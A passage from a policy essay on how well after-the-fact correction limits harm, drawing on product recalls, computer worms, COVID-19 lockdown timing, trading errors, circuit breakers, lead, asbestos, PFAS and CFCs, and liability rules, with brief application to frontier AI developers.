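More recent figures are better. Recall Masters, which sells recall services to car dealers, found that many 2025 recalls had repair rates above 90 per cent within their first year, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. Earlier first-year rates were often well below 70 per cent. But Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) adds that completion has historically stalled between 75 and 87 per cent, so a good first year may do little to get the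 last fifth of the cars repaired.

Most household products have no register of owners. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that recalls corrected about 65 per cent of affected products overall, but only about 6 per cent of those already in consumers' hands. Shops can clear their shelves in a day, but a family may never hear that its heater is a fire risk. The true figure for consumers is probably higher, because people may throw away a cheap recalled product without telling anyone, but it would still be a poor result for a product that could burn down a house.

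### Takata's airbags

The largest car recall in American history involved airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill the bag in a crash, made by the Japanese supplier Takata. The inflators used a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant could burn too fast and burst the canister, spraying metal fragments at the people in the car. Takata admitted in a plea agreement that it had known from about 2000 that some inflators had ruptured in tests, and that it had given carmakers false data (Justice Department, *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*).

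*Supplemental Statement for the Record* (Borris, 2015) sets out what NHTSA knew and when. An inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in May 2004, but Honda and Takata told the agency they considered it an anomaly. After four more ruptures, Honda recalled 3,940 cars in November 2008. Takata had told Honda that the fault came from poor handling of the propellant at one plant during a few weeks in 2000. In May 2009, a driver in Oklahoma died in a car that the recall did not cover. Takata then blamed a particular press at the plant, Honda recalled every car that might contain propellant from that press, and NHTSA closed its inquiry.

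Each explanation fitted the known ruptures until an airbag ruptured in a car outside the recall. Honda had recalled more than a million vehicles by the end of 2011. Passenger airbags then also began to burst, and Takata identified further manufacturing errors. The companies and NHTSA did not begin to test whether heat and humidity were responsible until 2014, after six ruptures in cars from Florida and Puerto Rico. Takata acknowledged a nationwide defect in May 2015, eleven years after the Alabama crash.

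Fraud explains some of this delay, and a more honest supplier might have prompted an earlier recall. But correction after the fact usually depends on information from the company that has the most to lose by disclosing it.

Carmakers then had to replace far more inflators than anyone could supply. NHTSA put the oldest cars in the hottest places first and set deadlines that ran until 2020. Some owners received a new inflator of the same faulty design to keep them safer while they waited for a permanent one. NHTSA counts about 67 million recalled airbags, 28 deaths in the United States and at least 400 alleged injuries. It knew of seven of those deaths in October 2015, so three-quarters of the 28 became known after Takata had admitted the defect.

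Several of the later victims were in cars that had been recalled years earlier. Consumer Reports' *Takata Airbag Recall* describes a 2002 Honda Accord that was never brought in for repair, although Honda had tried to reach its owners more than 100 times since 2011 by letter, phone, email and in-person visits. In January 2021, its airbag killed a driver who was not the registered owner. About 4.8 million repairs were still outstanding in July 2026, and the number was falling partly because people were scrapping old cars. Earlier that year, Fiat Chrysler had told the owners of its remaining 225,000 or so unrepaired vehicles not to drive them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

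Takata's airbag inflators took much longer to correct than Vioxx but killed far fewer people. An inflator can only hurt someone in a crash that sets off the airbag, and even then most of Takata's worked properly. NHTSA advised drivers not to disconnect recalled airbags because they were still much more likely to save someone than kill them. American deaths have averaged fewer than two a year since the first in 2009. The slow response did limited damage because the harm accumulated slowly and each rupture affected only one car. Vioxx was harming people many times faster, so a four-year response was far too slow.

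### Recalls by software update

Carmakers can now fix some defects remotely. Digital Dealer reports 119 software recalls in 2025, covering 8.19 million vehicles. Some of these still need a visit to a dealer, but in others the company sends the new software over a mobile or wireless connection, so it doesn't need the owner's address and the owner doesn't need to take the car in. A provider can similarly change an AI model that runs on its own computers.

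The best-known example is Tesla's December 2023 recall of just over two million cars, nearly all that the company had sold in the United States. The recall concerned Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA had been investigating crashes for more than two years and had concluded that the system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to send an update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers.

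This was a much better way to reach cars than letters and door-to-door visits. No one had to track down missing owners, as in the Takata recalls, and the age of the car hardly mattered.

In April 2024, however, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked. Tesla had reported 20 crashes involving cars that already had it, and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes don't prove that the update failed, since some drivers will crash with any system. A fair test would compare crash rates before and after the update. But the crashes show that a carmaker can complete a recall while the danger remains. Replacing a defective inflator removes the defect, whereas Tesla's update had to change how drivers behaved, and nobody could be sure in advance that more alerts would do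 that.

Remote updates save time only at the fourth step. Investigators still needed years to link the crashes to the system's design and get Tesla to act, and in that period they found at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse appeared to have played a part. Even an instant update would have come too late for the people killed in those crashes. Remote updating also lets a company send a faulty update to millions of cars before anyone notices the fault.

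## What if a harm spreads faster than institutions can act?

Harms like those from Takata's airbags build up at a fairly steady rate, so a response that takes twice as long allows about twice as much damage. Other harms grow by copying. Each infected person or computer infects others, so each day of delay allows more damage than the day before.

A harm that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a response time of T days. If it doubles every two days, one case becomes 1,024 over a 20-day response but only 32 over a 10-day response. Halving the response time reduces the growth factor to its square root, which in this example prevents about 97 per cent of the cases.

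A harm spreads more slowly as fewer potential victims remain. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues use an equation from epidemiology to describe the spread of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β is the contact rate, the infected share grows at the rate βi(1 − i). While i is small, growth is almost exponential. Later, growth slows because most of the worm's copies go to machines that already have it, an effect called saturation.

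Saturation limits how much a faster response can help, because an agency that is several times too slow can speed up a great deal and still act after most people have been harmed. In a population of 1,000 with one initial case and the same initial doubling time of two days, this equation gives about 31 cases by day 10, 506 by day 20 and 970 by day 30. Responding on day 10 instead of day 20 therefore prevents about 475 cases, but responding on day 30 instead of day 60 prevents only about 30.

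### Doubling in seconds and in days

The Slammer worm began to spread at about 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put its initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm slowed before then, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). It carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, disrupting cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's data terminals.

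Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The operators were also lucky that Slammer used a channel that little else needed. If it had used the channel for web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

Owners could have prevented all this by installing a patch that Microsoft had released before anyone publicly disclosed the flaw. But patching was slow even in an emergency. The Code Red worm spread over fourteen hours in 2001, and Moore and colleagues report that it took sixteen days for most of the affected machines to get the patch.

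Their simulations suggested that a defence had to work automatically and within minutes. *Reaction times*, by CAIDA, the internet research group that studied both worms, gives figures for a worm that sends ten probes a second. To limit infection to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day, a system that blocks traffic from known infected machines must react in under 25 minutes. A system that recognises the worm's code has up to three hours, because one description of the code identifies every copy. By comparison, Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine early in its spread.

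Epidemics give officials more time, but the harm still multiplies while they delay. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave of COVID-19, calculates that delaying the whole response by one doubling time would have doubled hospital admissions and deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England were growing 1.21-fold a day in early March 2020. At that rate, cases double in under four days and grow about 3.8-fold in a week.

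England began voluntary distancing on 17 March and a mandatory lockdown on 24 March. In the model, starting both a week earlier reduced confirmed cases up to 1 June by 74 per cent and total deaths by about 34,000. It also cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, so an earlier response would have been less disruptive.

The model assumes that the government's measures slowed the growth in cases, that each took effect abruptly, and that the same share of confirmed patients would have died. Arnold and colleagues were less sure of their estimates for deaths than for cases, partly because distancing rules probably did less to protect people in care homes.

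Other estimates are lower. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2020 American model by Sen Pei and colleagues, in which acting a week earlier avoided 54 per cent of reported deaths by 3 May. Johns Hopkins' review of that work, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, objects that the model lumps different measures together and applies mainly to large cities.

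The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives a figure of about 23,000 fewer deaths in England if lockdown had come a week earlier. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026), writing for Britain's statistics regulator, objected that the report's executive summary overstated the figure's certainty, and pointed out that the model had also moved the voluntary measures earlier. Connah's reply for the inquiry, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that the wording was too definitive but stood by the finding that lockdown came a week late. None of these models isolates the effect of lockdown. They are better evidence of the harm done by delaying a whole response by a week, which they all estimate to be very large.

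### Spread, damage and repair

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The Stack reported that the update had crashed more than 8.5 million machines by then.

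Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet connected, but it did not repair the ones that had already crashed. Many of those could not stay running long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to work on them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The repairs came too late for airline passengers who had already missed their flights.

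People often confuse how fast a product spreads, how fast its damage spreads and how fast anyone can repair that damage. A product that is adopted slowly can still cause damage quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused crashes as it spread, but damage can also come years after a product is installed, as when the Slammer worm reached vulnerable copies of SQL Server that had long been on computers.

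The stockbroker Knight Capital nearly went bankrupt in 2012 because of code it had stopped using in 2003. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of eight servers while installing new trading software that July. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code on that server, which kept sending trades after those orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

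This harm started at such a high rate that it did not need to double. Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While hurrying to find the cause, engineers made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to misfire too. Within a year of the error, Knight had merged with another firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported the penalty Knight paid.

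Knight also had an earlier chance to learn from a smaller mistake. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Small errors can teach a company how to avoid large ones, as Wildavsky argued, but only if it also looks for related faults.

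### Responses installed in advance

When damage spreads in minutes, people rarely have time to trace its cause and agree on what to do, so the first response has to be automatic. American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by a set percentage. The first threshold is now 7 per cent, and the halt begins whether or not anyone knows why prices are falling.

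The evidence on whether these halts calm markets is mixed. They took effect four times in March 2020, and *Circuit breakers and market quality* finds that prices then steadied and trading costs fell. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds that they stabilised markets overall, though prices swung more just after trading resumed. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the market later fell almost twice as far as the threshold on one of the four days.

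Circuit breakers may also encourage the panic they are meant to stop, if traders rush to sell before a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds this "magnet effect" in both a theoretical model and market data, but *Circuit breakers and market quality* finds that traders held back before the 2020 halts.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 per cent move and a halt for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. On the first day, prices hit the second threshold about six minutes after trading resumed. Both halts took effect again three days later, and regulators suspended the system the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the system failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The two thresholds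 were so close that a small further fall could shut the market for the day, which gave investors a reason to sell quickly.

An automatic stop would have suited Knight better, since its problem was a faulty machine rather than frightened traders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. For more than a year, Knight had failed to comply with an SEC rule that required brokers to have controls that would stop such orders.

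Software companies can also limit damage by releasing an update in stages. They send it to a small group of users, watch for trouble, and then either send it to more users or withdraw it. Before its faulty update in July 2024, CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its main program, but not with the smaller, frequent updates that help it detect new kinds of attack. It now stages those too. If the July update had first gone to only 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, and engineers had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed. But staging also means that customers in later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

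Staging reveals only the faults that appear while somebody is watching the early groups. The flaw in CrowdStrike's program had been present since February 2024, but testing and several earlier updates did not expose it because none of them used the data field that caused the crash. Google had a similar problem in June 2025, when a fault in new code disrupted its cloud services around the world. A blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that it had released the code region by region, but that the faulty part never ran during the release. A change to Google's policy data activated it two weeks later.

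Circuit breakers and staged releases are partly ex ante and partly ex post controls, because someone must set them up in advance but they act only after something has gone wrong. They don't require an inventor to prove that a product is safe, so a supporter of permissionless innovation could accept them more readily than a licence. They still require some foresight, because their designers must choose what to measure and what reading triggers a response.

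### Do fast harms burn themselves out?

People often notice fast harms quickly, which makes them easier to correct than their speed suggests. Doctors could miss the pattern with Vioxx, but millions of computers crashing on the same morning are obvious, and the cause is usually the latest change. In the 2025 Google Cloud outage, Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). They switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. GitLab, an affected customer, records in its *Incident Review* that it fully recovered two hours and 40 minutes after its first alerts.

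Some fast harms also slow down without much official help. Slammer's copies competed for the same network capacity, so the worm's growth soon slowed. In an epidemic, people may start avoiding each other before the law requires it. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of COVID-19 on the island of Ireland, finds that starting the second lockdown a week earlier would have had no clear effect on hospital admissions. People had already been reducing their contacts. But in most of the study's other scenarios, an earlier lockdown substantially reduced admissions. In England, voluntary distancing cut daily growth in cases from about 21 per cent to 6 per cent, but at that rate cases still doubled every twelve days.

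Slammer had already infected most of the machines it could by the time it slowed down. Some fast harms are also hard to notice. COVID-19 spread quickly, but Britain had so little testing that by 13 March 2020 the true number of cases was several times what officials had previously estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Operators noticed Slammer because it flooded their networks. Moore and colleagues warn that if a similar worm stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably need hours or days to identify it. It could then lie dormant on tens of thousands of computers, and many of their owners might never find out.

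## What if a harm stays hidden for decades?

Some pollutants harmed people for decades before anyone could prove it. The delay between exposure to a hazard and visible harm is called latency. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs caused by asbestos, generally appears at least 30 to 40 years after exposure, according to *Asbestos Consumption and Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality Trends in the Major User Countries* (Gariazzo, Gasparrini and Marinaccio, 2023).

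Suppose a new material causes a disease that appears 35 years after exposure, and regulators ban the material ten years after the first workers fall ill. Exposure lasts 45 years, and people keep falling ill until year 80. If regulators had banned the material on the day of the first illness, exposure would still have lasted 35 years, so the faster ban would have prevented less than a quarter of it.

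Proof is also harder when a disease has many other causes, as with Vioxx and heart attacks. Asbestos killed more than 200,000 people in 2021, more than 189,000 of them through lung cancer, according to ILCN, a lung cancer news service. But smoking causes far more lung cancer than asbestos does, so asbestos's link to lung cancer was harder to see than its link to mesothelioma, which has few other causes.

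Other harms are spread so thinly that no victim can notice them. Leaded petrol may have cost children 5 to 10 IQ points, according to studies cited by the trade magazine Petroleum Australia, but no parent could tell that their child would otherwise have scored higher. And if a pollutant reaches everyone, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison.

### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021), and leaded petrol went on sale two years later. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the following year. Shortly before it met, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal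 use before the public noticed. After the conference, a government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good reason for a ban but recommended further study. Scientists paid by the lead industry did most of that research for the next forty years.

Researchers had treated the amount of lead in ordinary people as natural, but in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that it was about 100 times the natural amount. American regulators ordered refiners to start reducing lead in 1973. It helped that lead ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to control other pollutants.

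The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1996, but Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* notes that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol less than twenty years before the global phase-out was complete. Innospec, the British company that had become the main remaining supplier of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, used up its stocks in July 2021, nearly a century after the first medical warnings (Kannampilly, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, 2021).

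UNEP, the UN's environment programme, estimates that the bans save more than 1.2 million lives a year. Michigan Public also reports a UN estimate that they save $2.44 trillion a year. The second figure is less certain because it includes the value of lower crime, and researchers disagree about how much lead contributed to crime. The average lead level in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s. Stopping the exposure therefore worked, but it did not restore the abilities of people who had grown up breathing lead.

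### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 two government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined, and Britain soon required factories to control the dust. Those rules did little for the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished products. Researchers produced strong evidence linking asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma in 1960, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The EU-wide ban took full effect in 2005. In the United States, a court overturned most of a ban in 1991, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban chrysotile, the only type still imported, until 2024. Russia, China and India still use chrysotile.

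Estimates of asbestos deaths vary. WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work, based on 2016 data. Takala's (2025) slides for a conference in Norway give 233,710 deaths from work-related asbestos cancers in 2023, and a competing estimate of 305,000 asbestos deaths from all exposures.

Deaths from asbestos have not clearly begun to fall, even though many countries banned it decades ago. *Global Trends in Asbestos Related Mesothelioma Mortality From 1990 to 2021* finds that annual deaths from mesothelioma rose from 13,763 to 29,619 over that period. Part of the increase comes from a larger and older population, but many of those who died had inhaled asbestos dust before their countries banned it. Bans also leave existing asbestos in place. *Asbestos*, an article from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, reports that buildings and other products still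 contain millions of tons of it.

### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many hardly break down in nature. The American company DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in 1951, and its toxicologists knew by 1961 that such chemicals enlarged rats' livers. In 1975 two academic scientists who had found an unidentified fluorine compound in blood from American blood banks asked the manufacturer 3M whether its products could be the source. 3M's chemists matched the compound to PFOS, another PFAS, but the company did not tell the EPA until 1998 that PFOS was widespread in people's blood.

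3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. Other large manufacturers agreed in 2006 to phase out PFOA by 2015, and an international treaty restricted PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. The EPA did not set enforceable national limits for either chemical in drinking water until 2024, 63 years after DuPont's early rat studies. The following year, it said it intended to give water companies until 2031 to comply.

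The harms of PFAS are less certain than those of lead or asbestos. A panel of scientists that studied people living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia concluded in 2012 that PFOA was probably linked to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Researchers know much less about most other PFAS, and nobody has a reliable worldwide death toll. A 2019 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers put the health costs in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year, but that estimate was extrapolated from a small number of studies.

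Secrecy delayed action on PFAS more than the slow appearance of harm did. Companies had found warning signs in animals and in human blood, but outsiders could not act on results they had not seen.

### The ozone layer

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are the best example of a successful late correction. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, helped develop them in 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. They don't burn, aren't very toxic, and are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that, because of this stability, CFCs would eventually drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

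The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. A few other countries did the same, but manufacturers kept selling CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning. In May 1985, three British scientists reported severe springtime ozone loss over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

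Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had firm evidence tying the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. An aircraft expedition was still gathering the measurements that would provide it. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* that man-made chemicals are the main cause of the hole.

The original Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened it several times as the evidence improved, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, calculates that they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The UN estimated in 2009 that action on CFCs since 1987 had prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013).

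The ozone layer's repair will take much longer than the phase-out. Under current policies, the UN's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans. In November 2026, NOAA reported the seventh-largest Antarctic hole in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). It attributed the hole's size to unusual weather and still expected recovery later this century.

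Scientists also track how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine the stratosphere contains. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the projected return to pre-1980 levels moved later, from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 one. The causes include changes to the models and unexpected emissions.

The ozone layer's recovery may slip further because the treaty still lets companies use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The treaty exempts this use because experts in the 1990s thought that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and finds that feedstock use rose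 by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The paper projects that, if leakage stays at that rate, ozone over the middle latitudes will return to 1980 levels in 2073 instead of 2066.

### Why ozone was easier to fix

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to regulate. Those companies could also sell substitutes. Some early substitutes still damaged ozone a little, and others are strong greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to cut back. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch and still do. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a fund of $695 million for the next three years. The atmosphere also slowly removes CFCs, and sunlight makes new ozone, so nobody has to collect the gas already released.

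Leaded petrol met several of these conditions. A few firms made the additive, and refiners could improve petrol in other ways, such as adding alcohol. It still took far longer to remove, partly because nobody could point to an obvious injury like the ozone hole. Asbestos came from mines in many countries, and demolition workers must still remove it building by building. Companies often replaced one PFAS with another that raised similar concerns. Water companies can filter PFAS out of drinking water, but nobody has an affordable way to remove them from soil and rivers everywhere. By the time the harm was clear, whole industries depended on these materials, as Collingridge would have expected.

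The ozone case also involved luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen observed that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

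### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected histories like these in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*). The editors asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it (European Environment Agency, *Twelve late lessons*). The second volume, in 2013, had 20 case studies, including one on leaded petrol (IISD, 2013).

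Every case in the 2001 volume was a false negative, in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false positives, where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For a chapter in the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. Most came from a few works by critics of regulation, including a 1995 book by Wildavsky.

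A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, claims that considered only one of several risks, or cases where a precaution would have created a different danger.

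Only four cases met both conditions. The United States put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, held back food irradiation, and planted extra maize against a blight that did not return. In 1976 it also began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that it led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long.

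The evidence gives only weak support to Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. *Late lessons* selected cases that had already gone wrong, and anyone who looks back from a disaster can usually find an early warning. Policymakers need to know how many equally credible warnings turned out to be wrong. If ten disasters each had a warning but 500 harmless products had similar ones, acting on every warning would mean restricting 510 products to prevent ten disasters. That might still be worthwhile if the disasters were as bad as asbestos, but we can't learn the actual ratio from the case studies. We can't learn it from the list of 88 either, because that list is a collection of critics' examples and not a sample of past warnings.

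The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. It is too narrow, according to an article from the business association Cambridge Network. Regulators can overreact to a real but small risk, and that would not count as an error under Hansen and Tickner's test. Hansen and Tickner reject the American slowdown in building nuclear plants as an example, partly because cost and waste also contributed to it and no law imposed it. But if the slowdown kept coal plants running, it could have caused many deaths even though the risk of a reactor accident was real.

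The "uncertain" third is also a problem, because it is very hard to prove something harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the UN's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They put mobile phones in the uncertain group, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

These criticisms weaken the claim that false alarms are rare, but don't change what happened with lead, asbestos, PFAS and CFCs. Correction worked in that governments eventually cut people's exposure to all four, at least in many countries. But it came late and left most injuries unrepaired. The first treaty on CFCs came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and Britain's full ban on asbestos came 101 years after Deane's warning about it. People who had already developed cancer or lost some of their mental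 ability could not get their health back.

Better monitoring could have shortened some of these delays without requiring anyone to get permission to sell a product. If the law had required 3M to publish its blood tests in the 1970s, regulators could have started work on PFAS two decades earlier. A supporter of permissionless innovation could accept a duty to publish such results. Monitoring would not have been enough for CFCs, because the only early warning came from theory, and by the time the damage was measurable, the stratosphere already held decades' worth of emissions.

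## Can lawsuits and insurance deter a harm too large to pay for?

The prospect of being sued for compensation can lead a company to prevent harms that money cannot undo, such as cancer caused by asbestos. Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance of an explosion that would cost its neighbours $10 million. If the owner must pay for the damage, the expected cost is $100,000, so it makes sense to spend $50,000 on a valve that removes the risk. Relying on lawsuits suits permissionless innovation, because nobody has to approve the factory's plans and its owner decides which precautions are worth buying.

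Courts use two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American economist Steven Shavell found that the choice between lawsuits and safety regulation depends on four things. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. They lose that advantage if a company could not pay for all the harm, or if its victims might never sue. Administrative costs tend to favour lawsuits, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators must inspect safe companies too.

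Slow and hidden harms often escape lawsuits. Someone who develops mesothelioma forty years after working in a shipyard may not know who supplied the asbestos, and the supplier may have closed. A child who lost a few IQ points to leaded petrol could not have proved it in court. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, know more about their products than any regulator does, which favours liability, but the worst harms could cost far more than the developers can pay. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes escape paying.

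### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

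In a simplified version of Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. Society is best off when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A company with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it ignores any damage beyond what it owns.

Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. A precaution that costs $500 million would remove the risk, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But if the developer is worth only $10 billion, it expects to pay at most 1 per cent of that, or $100 million. It rejects the precaution because buying it would cost its owners more than they expect to lose in damages.

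Shavell shows that a negligence rule reduces this problem, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the same developer could halve the risk for $60 million, it would refuse under strict liability, because its expected payment would fall by only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, if a court would accept the measure as proper care, taking it would save the developer the whole $100 million, so it would spend the $60 million. But even under a negligence rule, the developer wouldn't spend $500 million to avoid an expected payment of $100 million.

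Some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could be one of three American companies to go public that year at a value above $1 trillion. A company that size could in principle pay for $100 billion in damage, so it would buy the $500 million precaution. It would be in the smaller firm's position only if the damage could reach about $10 trillion. However, a company's market value depends on the profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy much of that value just when the company had to compensate victims. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

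The size of the company makes no difference if it causes human extinction, because no court would remain to award damages. The expected legal cost of causing extinction is therefore zero. The company's managers have a strong reason to be careful, since they would die too, but that reason reflects the value they put on their own lives and those of people they care about. Liability is supposed to make them count the harm to everyone else.

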